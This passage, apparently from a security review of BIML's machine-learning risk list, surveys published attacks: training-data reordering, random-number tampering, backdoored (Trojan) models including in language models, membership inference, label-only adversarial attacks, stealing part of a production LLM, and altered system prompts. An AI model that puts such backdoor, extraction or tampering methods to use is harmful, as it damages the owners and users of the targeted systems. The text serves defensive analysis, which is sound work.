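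Software usually makes such splits at random, so BIML warned in [assembly:8:random] about attackers who control the source of randomness. Most programs use a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can calculate the same sequence. These numbers also set a network's initial parameters, which BIML covered in [alg:4:randomness], and the order of its training examples, which BIML did not mention.

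*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, showed that an attacker can interfere with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, by changing the order of the training data. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the parameters would reduce the error on them, makes a small change in that direction and moves on to the next batch. The attacker's code sits between the stored data and the training program, for example in the operating system, and does not need access to the model.

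During the first pass through the data, the attack code only observes the batches and trains its own small model on them. It then ranks the examples by how poorly that model performs on them and delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest first.

This works because every step starts where the previous one ended. Two batches are enough to see the effect. Suppose the parameters start at $\theta_1$ and the learning rate (the size of the steps) is $\eta$. At that starting point, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the slopes of the error on the two batches, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ describe how those slopes change as the parameters move. After both steps the parameters are

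$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

The middle term is the same in either order, but the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_1\, g_2$ if the second batch goes first. A whole pass through the data produces one such term for every pair of batches, and the attacker tries to order the batches so that these terms push the parameters the wrong way.

The researchers tested this on two collections of small images and one of news articles. The ranges cover four different orderings.

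| Dataset | Test accuracy without attack | Same batches in a new order | Examples regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column understates the attack's effect on the image models because it shows their best scores, which came from the first pass, before any regrouping. After regrouping, the image models mostly did no better than guessing. By contrast, reordering whole batches had essentially no effect on the news classifier.

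Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with genuine, correctly labelled images. The attacker calculates how a batch of doctored images would change the model's parameters, then looks for ordinary images that would change them in nearly the same way. When the attacker had full access to the model and used a large flag-like pattern as the trigger, the model gave 91% of test images with the pattern the label the attacker wanted, compared with over 99% when the training images were doctored. Without access to the model, the best result was 68%. A trigger of nine white lines reached only 34%, even with access.

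An attacker whose code is already in the data pipeline could also simply alter the images as they pass through. The advantage of reordering to the attacker is that someone who inspects the data will find nothing wrong with it.

Two of the researchers later took part in an attack on the random number generator itself. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, targeted randomised smoothing, a method for estimating how much an attacker would have to alter an input to change a model's answer. It adds random noise to an image thousands of times and counts the model's answers. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common answers and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, the answer should be safe within a distance of

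$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The formula is valid only if the noise follows a bell curve too.

The attackers modified the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. In the strongest version, they fixed one bit of each 64-bit number so that the noise was always positive. They tested the attack on 500 images. Among the images whose answer stayed the same, the safe distance more than doubled for 18%, and in the worst case it was 81 times too large. The generator's output still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the American standards agency, at their default settings.

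Some software has weak randomness by default, so an attacker does not always need to tamper with it. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) reviewed popular libraries in *One RNG to Rule Them All* and found that Keras used the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. TensorFlow Federated trains a shared model on data from many participants and can add noise to protect their privacy, but it seeded some of that noise from the system clock. A participant who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has about ten million possible seeds to try, which a computer can do quickly. With the right seed, the participant can subtract the noise.

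BIML had rightly warned about exactly this use of random numbers in [alg:4:randomness]. Less evidence supports its warning about dataset splits. Prabhu and colleagues list splitting as a possible target for attackers, but they cite no attack on it.

The last entry in this group, [alg:9:hyperparameters], covers settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. If the rate is too high, each step overshoots and the model may never settle, while a rate that is too low may leave the model still poor when training ends. An insider could edit one number in a configuration file without touching the data, code or random numbers. If the change were small enough, the model would be only slightly worse, and colleagues would probably blame bad luck.

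### Whether data matter more than the algorithm

McGraw and colleagues said they would "go out on a limb" and call data the most important thing to secure in a machine learning system. They thought the learning algorithm posed far less risk. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw later estimated, from judgement rather than measurement, that the data used to train, test and operate a system accounts for 60% or more of its overall security risk.

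The three data components account for 28 of the 78 risks in BIML's list, or 36%, and adding the five input risks brings the total to 42%. But these counts are a poor measure of risk because the list doesn't give the likelihood or impact of each entry.

In Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, McGraw gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and was soon posting racist messages. The users who taught it to do this needed no access to its code. The poisoning experiments also suggest that attackers don't need such access, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

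The data-ordering attacks are harder to classify. The models failed even though every example was genuine and correctly labeled. This could be called a data problem, because the attacker controls the supply of data, or an algorithm problem, because gradient descent relies on a random order that nobody checks. BIML put randomness under both dataset assembly and the learning algorithm. Any percentage depends on how such cases are classified, as does McGraw's older estimate that design flaws cause half of all security problems.

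McGraw's claim holds up better as advice about where to look first. Anyone can post a comment on a web page, while a data-ordering attack requires code inside the victim's training system. So more people can attack the data, even if an attack on the training procedure does just as much damage.

### Test results that mislead

Engineers rely on tests to catch all these problems, but seven entries describe ways tests can fail. Some are simple, such as BIML's example for [data:3:disimilarity], in which a system learns six categories but is tested on only two of them. Others involve dishonesty, such as [eval:3:cooking the books], where somebody picks test data that make the system look good.

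[alg:10:hyperparameter sensitivity] describes how engineers can unintentionally mislead themselves when choosing a model's settings. Suppose they try 100 combinations of settings, each of which gives a model with a true accuracy of 80%, and compare the models on 1,000 validation images. Chance alone typically shifts each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 83%. The engineers will pick that model and believe they have found better settings, although all 100 are equally good. A fresh test set, used only once, would show the true figure.

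The same thing happens between research groups. Under [alg:2:reproducibility], BIML complained that researchers often adjust their own system until it beats an older one that they haven't tuned in the same way. They also leave out details that others would need to repeat the work. BIML wrote that even with all the details, running the same training process on a different graphics processor can give dramatically different results.

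Irreproducible results are mainly a scientific problem, but they also help attackers avoid detection. If accuracy normally varies by two points between training runs, an engineer who sees a two-point drop has no reason to suspect tampering with the learning rate or the order of the data. Repeating the run will not show whether tampering occurred if every run gives a different result.

A fixed seed removes some of this variation, but it makes the random numbers predictable. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the software library JAX makes users supply their own seeds so that code is reproducible, which also makes users responsible for the seeds' security. BIML listed reproducibility and randomness as separate risks and did not discuss the conflict between them. Engineers can reduce this conflict by choosing an unpredictable seed for each run and storing it securely, so that only they can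 repeat the run.

### Overfitting and what it gives attackers

BIML put overfitting among its ten most important risks and wrote that overfit models are "particularly easy to attack". That claim is well supported for attacks that extract information about training data, but BIML offered only a short argument for it in the case of adversarial examples.

The basic extraction attack is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Overfitting makes this attack easier because the model does better on records it has memorized.

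A very crude attack already shows the effect. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half of the records the attacker tries really were in the training data, the attacker will be right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. If the two are equal, the attacker might as well flip a coin.

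Shumailov and colleagues trained an image classifier normally on CIFAR-100, and it classified 99.96% of its training images and 75.56% of its test images correctly, so this attacker would be right 62% of the time. After one of their reordering attacks, the figures were 100% and 53.05%, which would raise the attacker's success rate to 73%. The researchers did not test membership inference, but they said their attack promotes memorization. Overfitting can therefore result from an attack as well as from engineers' mistakes.

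The formal analysis in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) cites several experimental studies that also link the two, and adds that overfitting tends to occur with complex models or too little training data. Eliminating overfitting removes one cause of leaks, but others may remain. BIML gave an example under [alg:6:confidentiality]. A medical system that uses k-nearest neighbours has to keep patients' records on the server that answers queries, because the method classifies a new case by comparing it with stored ones.

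BIML argued that an overfit model is vulnerable to adversarial examples because it works like a lookup table. It gives the right answer for the exact examples it has memorized, so an attacker may need to change one of them only slightly to get a wrong answer. This is plausible for an extreme case of overfitting, but BIML cited no experiment.

Models that generalize well can have the same weakness. Spammers can fool even a filter that has learned correctly by padding their messages with words that really are more common in legitimate mail. The research on leaks does not help BIML here either, since membership inference depends on how differently a model treats training records and new ones, which does not measure how small a change to an input would produce a wrong answer.

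## Risks after deployment: inputs, model, outputs and the surrounding system

BIML's other four components (inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs) concern a system in use and account for 22 of the 78 risks. Another ten risks apply to the system as a whole. McGraw and colleagues describe most of these risks in two or three sentences, and some entries repeat the same problem. For example, output that feeds back into the system appears under raw data, inputs and outputs.

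### Inputs that an attacker controls

Adversarial examples are first on BIML's list of the ten most important risks, although in that entry, [input:1:adversarial examples], BIML mostly complains that they get too much attention. The next entry, [input:2:controlled input stream], covers people who control the system's input because the system is judging them, such as a loan applicant, a political dissident or somebody trying to log in. BIML did not explain how this risk differs from adversarial examples, but its examples suggest a difference.

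An attacker who controls the input stream may not need an adversarial example, which exploits a mistake in the model. Suppose a bank's model uses three months of account statements to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The applicant borrows $10,000 from a relative, keeps it in the account for three months and returns it after getting the loan. The statements are genuine and the model processes them correctly, so making the model less sensitive to small changes would not help. The bank needs information that the applicant doesn't control. BIML similarly recommended using several sensors that work differently, so that an attacker has to fool them all.

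Two other input problems can arise with less planning. An attacker can add noise to the system's surroundings [input:3:dirty input], perhaps by shining a bright light at a camera. Engineers can also cause problems by preparing live inputs differently from the training data [input:5:pre-processing replication]. Google's engineers would do this if their system split users' sentences differently from those in the training data.

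### Borrowed models

Many developers download a trained model and fine-tune it for their own task, because training one from scratch is expensive. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a Trojan [model:2:Trojan], a model that already contains a backdoor. For example, an attacker could train a face recognition model to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person. If a company builds a door lock on this model and tests it with ordinary photos, the lock will pass. Anyone wearing the glasses can then enter the building if that person has access.

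Publishing a Trojan model is easier in one way than poisoning someone else's training data, because the attacker chooses all the data and doesn't have to get any of it past the victim's filters. The backdoor may also remain after the victim fine-tunes the model, as Hu and colleagues found with language models.

Models that nobody has tampered with can cause problems too. An attacker can download a popular base model and search for adversarial examples, some of which will also fool fine-tuned versions the attacker has never seen. Developers may also use a model for a task it does not suit [model:1:improper re-use]. McGraw and colleagues asked people who publish models to describe exactly what their models do and how they control the risks on BIML's list.

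### Settings changed after the tests

Google's beam search has settings that an attacker could change without touching the model, and so do other generative systems. BIML's example in [inference:3:hyperparameters] is sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness a generative model uses. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software picks one at random with probability

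$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the worst candidate is now almost six times as likely. An attacker who makes this change after engineers have evaluated the system makes their results meaningless, and anyone who compares the deployed model with the tested one will find that they are identical.

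People have changed deployed systems in a similar way. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. None of these changes required access to the model's parameters.

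Companies that use a model on somebody else's server have even less control over such settings. They also reveal what they are working on [inference:5:user risk]. For instance, a drug company that sends candidate molecules to a remote model tells the model's owner which molecules it is interested in.

### Tampering with outputs in transit

An attacker who gets between a model and the recipient of its output can change that output without touching the model [output:1:direct]. McGraw and colleagues argued that such an attacker can hide "in plain sight" because people often use a model's output without checking it.

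Tampering with a model's output can be harder to detect than tampering with the output of a conventional program. If someone changes the tax on a payslip, an accountant can work out the correct figure from the tax rules. But a loan officer has no rules for checking a credit score that someone has changed from 580 to 640. Both scores look plausible, and a surprising one is easy to attribute to a pattern in the data that people missed.

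Engineers could check for tampered outputs by storing the inputs and running some of them through the model again. This works if the system always gives the same answer to the same input, but large language models often don't. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating, partly because a provider processes many customers' requests together and spreads them over different machines. A small mismatch is therefore not proof of tampering. A digital signature on each output would reveal tampering even if nobody understood the model, so the model's opacity is only part of the problem.

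BIML also claimed that opaque systems are much easier to attack than transparent ones [output:5:transparency], because it is harder to tell when something is going wrong in them. This is a good argument that transparency helps detect attacks, but not that it helps prevent them. For example, a dishonest applicant can use a bank's explanation of why it refused a loan to work out what to change. BIML discussed this kind of trade-off at length only for confidence scores.

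### What confidence scores give away

A classifier can return a label alone, such as "benign", or a label with a confidence score, such as "benign, 51%". A doctor who sees the score will probably order another test, but may send the patient home if shown only the label. BIML wrote in [inference:3:confidence scores] that a system without scores is much harder to use correctly.

Confidence scores also help attackers. Someone who wants a model to misclassify a photo can change a few pixels, see the score fall from 97% to 95%, keep the change and try another. Without scores, the attacker learns nothing until the label changes. BIML therefore advised engineers to be careful about what feedback they give and, under its principle of failing securely, suggested withholding low-confidence results from untrusted users.

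#### Adversarial examples

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) had already shown that attackers can manage without scores. It introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the model gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually makes it look more like the photo the attacker wants to use. At each step, the attacker moves the image in a random direction and then slightly towards the photo, keeping the result only if the model still gets it wrong. The final image looks almost exactly like the photo, but the model still mislabels it.

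On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving. An established attack with full access to the network needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and did not find smaller changes. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of hiding scores, because the established attack had access to the network's internals as well as its scores. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries to make a change that was merely hard to see. In one example, about 10,000 queries turned a picture of a Dalmatian into what people would clearly recognize as a cat, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

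Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognized brands and one that recognized celebrities. They ignored the confidence scores that Clarifai returned, but still made the models misclassify images. Most of these images looked almost the same as the originals, although some had slightly visible noise.

Attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a pattern of lighter and darker pixels based on the photo itself. Building this pattern takes no queries. The attack then flips parts of the pattern and keeps the flips that bring the photo closer to a wrong label. It fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 5% of its range. Successful attacks took 131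 queries on average, and half took 36 or fewer. On image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, the attack worked on 75% to 100% of images and took about 20 queries on average.

The figures of 1.2 million and 131 queries are not directly comparable. The Boundary Attack kept going until it could not make the change any smaller, while Liu and colleagues stopped once the change was within a fixed limit. They also accepted any wrong label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) still describes the number of queries as a major obstacle for attackers who want the smallest possible change. Someone who only wants to get a banned picture past a filter doesn't need the smallest change, and 20 queries cost almost nothing.

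Watching for suspicious queries did not help much either. Blacklight, a defence that looks for many nearly identical queries, caught almost all the rival attacks, but none of Liu and colleagues' attacks once they added random noise to each query. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, worked better. Against a model trained this way, their attack succeeded on only about half of the ImageNet images within 1,000 queries.

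#### Membership inference

Attackers can also carry out membership inference without confidence scores [model:4:training set reveal]. The usual method relies on models giving higher confidence scores to records they were trained on. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) describes an attack that gradually changes a record and measures how much change it takes to get a different label. If the label is hard to change, the record was probably in the training data.

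On CIFAR-100 images, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used scores. Matching the score-based attack took roughly 2,500 queries per record, which would have cost about $0.25 at one company's prices.

The researchers also tested MemGuard, a defence that distorts a model's confidence scores without changing its labels. The table gives the accuracy of each attack on four kinds of records. Half of the records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The crude attack relies only on whether the model classifies a record correctly.

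| Records | Crude attack | Attack using scores | Attack using scores, with MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Adult census data | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard made the score-based attack useless, and even the crude attack did better than it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues pointed out that this had to happen, because a defence that leaves every label unchanged cannot stop an attack that uses only labels. However, most of their models were badly overfitted to small training sets, so these percentages are too high for a typical product.

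An attack can also have good average accuracy without being reliable about any particular person. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) measured precision, the share of records picked out by an attack that really were in the training data. Earlier label-only attacks reached at most 71% on CIFAR-10, some with about 6,000 queries per image. OSLO reached 96.2% with a single query. The attacker trains similar models and uses them to alter an image just enough to fool a model that has never seen it. If the target model still classifies the altered image correctly, it probably trained on the original. The attacker needs data similar to the training data, and the 96.2% comes from a strict setting that may identify only a small fraction of the training images.

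Membership inference is harder against large language models, because they see most of their training text only a few times. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, measured how often an attack ranks a text from the training data above one that was not in it. Guessing would give 50%. Older label-only attacks scored 49% to 51%, the paper's new one 64%, and the best attacks with full access to the model's probabilities 66%. Access to the probabilities made more difference when false positives were limited to 1%. The best attack with that access then found 8.8% of the training texts, compared with 4.9% for the new label-only attack.

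#### Stealing part of a model

Hiding scores makes more difference to model theft [model:5:steal the box]. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, copied the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer is a table of numbers $W$, which turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g(p)$, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

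$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt. In one version of the language model LLaMA, $h$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than $h$ prompts can learn $h$ by counting those ways. With a little more algebra, the attacker can also recover $W$ from the same scores, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

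OpenAI returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used this to push other tokens into the returned list and work out their scores. OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers told them about the attack.

Removing the probabilities may not be enough if the bias setting stays. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used the rounding errors that occur when the bias is added to learn about hidden scores, though they could see only the tokens the model chose. They extracted the whole last layer of a small model this way, again up to a transformation.

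#### What honest users lose

Withholding scores also makes it harder for customers to check whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues found that they could detect changes to a language model by sending it the letter "x" every hour and comparing the probabilities of the first token in its answers. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and at GPT-4.1's prices it would cost $0.14 a year. Two methods that used only the model's answers were less sensitive and would cost $146 and $332. But only 23% of the working models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities.

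Customers could use such a test to catch some of the changes BIML warned about in [inference:3:hyperparameters], such as an altered system prompt. It would not catch a change of temperature, because it compares probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1. A company that hides its scores to frustrate attackers therefore also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that somebody has tampered with its system.

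Companies seem to be becoming more secretive. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they increasingly restrict access to token probabilities in newer closed models. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by asking a model the same question many times, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests, but this is slower and more expensive.

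BIML was right to urge care about exposing a model's output scores, but the evidence gives engineers little reason to treat hiding them as a defence against adversarial examples or membership inference. Hiding them is easier to justify when the model is valuable and the service lets customers adjust token scores. Otherwise, it makes sense to decide which scores to show based on what honest users need, and to assume that attackers can work from labels alone.

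### How an accurate detector can make a poor system

Some risks belong to the whole system rather than to any one component. In [system:6:cry wolf], a model raises so many false alarms that people stop paying attention. BIML considered this a particular problem for systems that detect intruders.

Suppose a company has a million logins a day, and 100 of them are by intruders. Its detector flags 99% of the intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore raises 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

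$$\frac{0.99 \times 100}{0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{99}{10{,}098} \approx 1\%$$

If the company has five analysts who can each check 100 alarms a day, and they pick alarms at random, they will find about five of the day's 100 intruders. The system as a whole therefore misses about 95% of intrusions, even though the detector is 99% accurate. Accuracy is also misleading here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

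To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the share of innocent logins that the detector flags from 1% to about 0.01%. They could also change the surrounding system by adding a second, equally accurate detector to check each alarm, which would leave about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they learned from the same data. Confidence scores would help too, because the analysts could check the most suspicious logins first.

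An attacker can make the problem worse by sending harmless traffic that looks suspicious. The dictionary attack on spam filters similarly worked by making people give up on the filter.

### Trusting a system too much or too little

BIML listed overconfidence and loss of confidence as separate risks. People who trust a model too much don't check its answers, so they are less likely to notice an attack on it [system:2:overconfidence]. People who see it make a few mistakes may abandon it even though it does better on average than the alternative [system:3:loss of confidence]. BIML's example was the reaction to self-driving cars killing pedestrians. Such reactions can spread to politicians and the public [system:4:public perception], as happened to some extent with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

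McGraw and colleagues described loss of confidence mainly as a misunderstanding by users who don't know the subtleties of machine learning. The analysts who receive 10,098 alarms a day ignore most of them for a different reason. They have no time to check them, and 99% are false, so explaining the detector to the analysts would not help.

Error propagation [system:5:error propagation] often starts when a confidence score is lost. Suppose one program predicts applicants' occupations from their emails and assigns a 60% probability that somebody is a student. It writes only "student" in a database, and a second program treats that entry as fact when it sets the person's credit limit. Engineers who test each program separately may find nothing wrong, because the second one handles real students correctly.

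Discrimination can also be hard to see in any single component [system:1:black box discrimination]. A lender may remove race from its data but keep postcodes, which often predict race well. Neither the list of postcodes nor the learning algorithm looks suspicious. Somebody has to compare the final decisions for different groups to find the problem.

### Insiders, commands and breakdowns

The last few system-wide risks are familiar from ordinary computer security, and BIML mostly explained what machine learning adds to them. An insider [system:8:insider] can do a lot of damage in any company, but McGraw and colleagues suggested that an insider who wants to avoid detection should poison training data, because such attacks are hard to spot. As in the Grok incidents, insiders may instead edit a system prompt, which takes only a few minutes and affects every user at once, although users may also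 notice it sooner.

BIML briefly describes the risk of mixing data with commands [system:9:API encoding]. The classic case is a website that asks for a name and inserts the answer directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database delete or reveal records. In the systems BIML had in mind, this could happen in the ordinary software around a model. Large language models receive both instructions and data as text, so a version of this problem, prompt injection, later became one of their main security risks.

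Finally, an attacker or an accident can put a system out of action [system:10:denial of service]. BIML warned that recovery may be impossible even if all the data survive, but did not say why. One likely reason is that repeating a training run may produce a different model, as BIML noted under reproducibility. An online system is even harder to rebuild, because its behaviour depends on everything it has received since deployment, and in what order. A company that has replaced its loan officers with such a system may also have nobody left who can do the work by hand.

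## What the component analysis added to attack taxonomies

BIML produced a taxonomy of attacks before its list of risks, so the two are easy to compare. McGraw and colleagues published the taxonomy in their August 2019 column and placed it on the drawing of their generic system in January 2020. They hoped that evidence of how people attack real systems would help engineers choose between designs.

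### Six kinds of attack

The taxonomy classifies attacks by whether they manipulate a system's behavior or extract secret information, and by whether they target the inputs, the training data or the model. Most of the examples below are BIML's.

| Attack | Example | Components involved |
|---|---|---|
| Data manipulation | Publishing false figures that a financial forecasting model will train on | Raw data, dataset assembly, datasets |
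| Input manipulation | Altering a recording so that software transcribes it as an unrelated text | Inputs |
| Model manipulation | Publishing a model with a hidden behaviour for others to adopt | Model |
| Data extraction | Querying a model to find out whose records it trained on | Datasets, through the model and outputs |
| Input extraction | Working out a patient's medical details from the drug dose a model recommended | Inputs, through the outputs |
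| Model extraction | Copying a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers | Model, through the outputs |

McGraw and colleagues marked manipulation attacks on the drawing in red at the point where the attacker interferes, and extraction attacks in blue along the path the information takes.

Sorting attacks by target clears up some confusing vocabulary. Researchers use "model inversion" for both data extraction and input extraction. If a hospital learns that its dosing model is vulnerable to model inversion, it can't tell from the name whether the attack exposes data about patients in the training set or about the patient being treated.

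Inputs and training data are harder to separate in an online system, which may later train on the inputs it receives. BIML separated the attacks by their effect. Input manipulation changes how the system treats the malicious input, while data manipulation changes how it treats later inputs. A single padded spam message could do both to a filter that trains on incoming mail. The padding gets the message into the inbox, and the filter then learns that the words in it are harmless.

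Some attacks in BIML's own list of risks do not fit any of the six categories, which cover attacks on the inputs, the training data and the model. One is changing a credit score on its way to a loan officer [output:1:direct], which BIML called the "second most obvious direct attack". Another is raising the sampling temperature of a language model [inference:3:hyperparameters], unless "model" includes every setting in the software around it. McGraw and colleagues had said they would mostly ignore attacks on infrastructure, which may explain why the categories leave these attacks out. But they found both problems when they went through the components one at a time.

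### Three attack surfaces

BIML also divided the attack surface into three parts. The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can feed in data, affect processing or take data out.

*Deployment* covers the model, the inference software and the computers they run on. Attackers can reach it most directly, and they can often study an interface or a device for as long as they like. *Engineering*, the work of building the system, is further from the finished system's behaviour but determines it completely, and sensitive data may be most exposed there. *Data sources* are further away still, but attackers may find them particularly easy to manipulate without anyone noticing.

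Attackers have used all three, at least in experiments. Those searching for adversarial examples send queries through deployment. The code that Shumailov and colleagues used to reorder training data runs inside engineering, and the fake comments that Graf and colleagues studied would sit on other people's websites.

McGraw and colleagues warned that deployment may be the wrong part to protect first if a system trains on public data, since an attacker who has already corrupted the data doesn't need to break the public interface. An engineer used to ordinary software would probably start with deployment because strangers can reach it. The boundaries between the three parts are rough, though, since engineers build the model before it moves into deployment, where an online system continues to train.

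### NIST's taxonomy

NIST published its own draft taxonomy in October 2019, between BIML's column and BIML's risk analysis. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the research and arranged the results under attacks, defences and consequences. It described each attack by its target, its technique and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker has only examples of inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker has something in between.

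Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intentions. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted.

NIST's draft recorded much more detail than BIML's taxonomy, as the dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter shows. In BIML's taxonomy, the attack is data manipulation. In NIST's draft, it would be indirect poisoning, because the attacker tampers with mail before the filter processes it, and a black-box attack, because the spammer doesn't need to know anything about the model. Its consequence would be a violation of availability, and the possible defences include Barreno and colleagues' method of rejecting messages that lower accuracy.

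McGraw and colleagues called the draft a helpful guide to the literature, but defended their own version as simpler and better suited to people trying to secure a system. They also argued that their distinction between manipulation and extraction corresponds to NIST's consequences, which is only partly true because manipulation covers both integrity and availability. For example, poisoning a spam filter to let advertisements through and poisoning it to block real mail are both data manipulation, but an engineer would look for missed spam in the first case and lost mail in the second.

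Neither taxonomy covers harm that occurs without an attacker. Tabassi and colleagues acknowledged that design flaws and biased data can also harm a system, but said the literature on adversarial machine learning does not treat these as security problems.

NIST withdrew the draft and published a replacement in March 2023, then published a much larger edition in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as large language models. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One capability is control of the source code, including the random number generator, which BIML had covered in its list of risks but not in its taxonomy.

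However, Vassilev and colleagues kept the old boundary. They left out both flaws that cause failures without an attacker and ordinary attacks on the computers that run a model.

The newest version of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft dated 9 November 2026 (Hamin, 2026), still arranges the subject by types of machine learning, stages of attack, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on agentic systems, which can take actions such as running other software. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft has a separate index of attacks on these systems and is open for public comment until 18 December.

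### One Trojan, five risks

McGraw and colleagues described an attack as "a coordinated exploit of a set of risks" rather than as a single risk. Different attacks can exploit the same risk.

The door lock with the Trojan face recognition model, which opens for anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses, is a good example of what the component analysis added. The attack is fairly realistic, since Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who poisoned face recognition systems using real sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Five of BIML's entries describe how the attack proceeds from a website to an open door.

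1. [alg:11:parameters] The attacker posts the model online and the lock company downloads it. BIML considered this risk "particularly acute" in machine learning, because people share models freely and assume that nobody would do such a thing.
2. [data:2:transfer] The company fine-tunes the model on photos of its customer's employees. This may not remove the backdoor, since attackers can design one to survive when the victim retrains the last few layers on clean data.
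3. [model:2:Trojan] The company installs the model, which has passed its tests with ordinary photos.
4. [output:5:transparency] A stranger wearing the glasses arrives and the lock opens. It gives no reason for its decision, so the decision looks like any other.
5. [system:2:overconfidence] The entry log shows the employee's name. The guards trust the lock and don't check who came in.

BIML did not trace an attack through its list like this, and doing so shows that some entries repeat each other. [alg:11:parameters], [data:2:transfer] and [model:2:Trojan] all cover the same bad download. The repetition is still useful if different people choose, fine-tune and install the model, because each of them has a chance to stop the attack.

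BIML listed no specific control for any of the five entries, so a designer has to work out where to intervene. The earliest opportunity is at download, when engineers can compare a file with its published cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. This would expose a model that somebody had swapped in transit, but not a backdoor that the publisher had planted.

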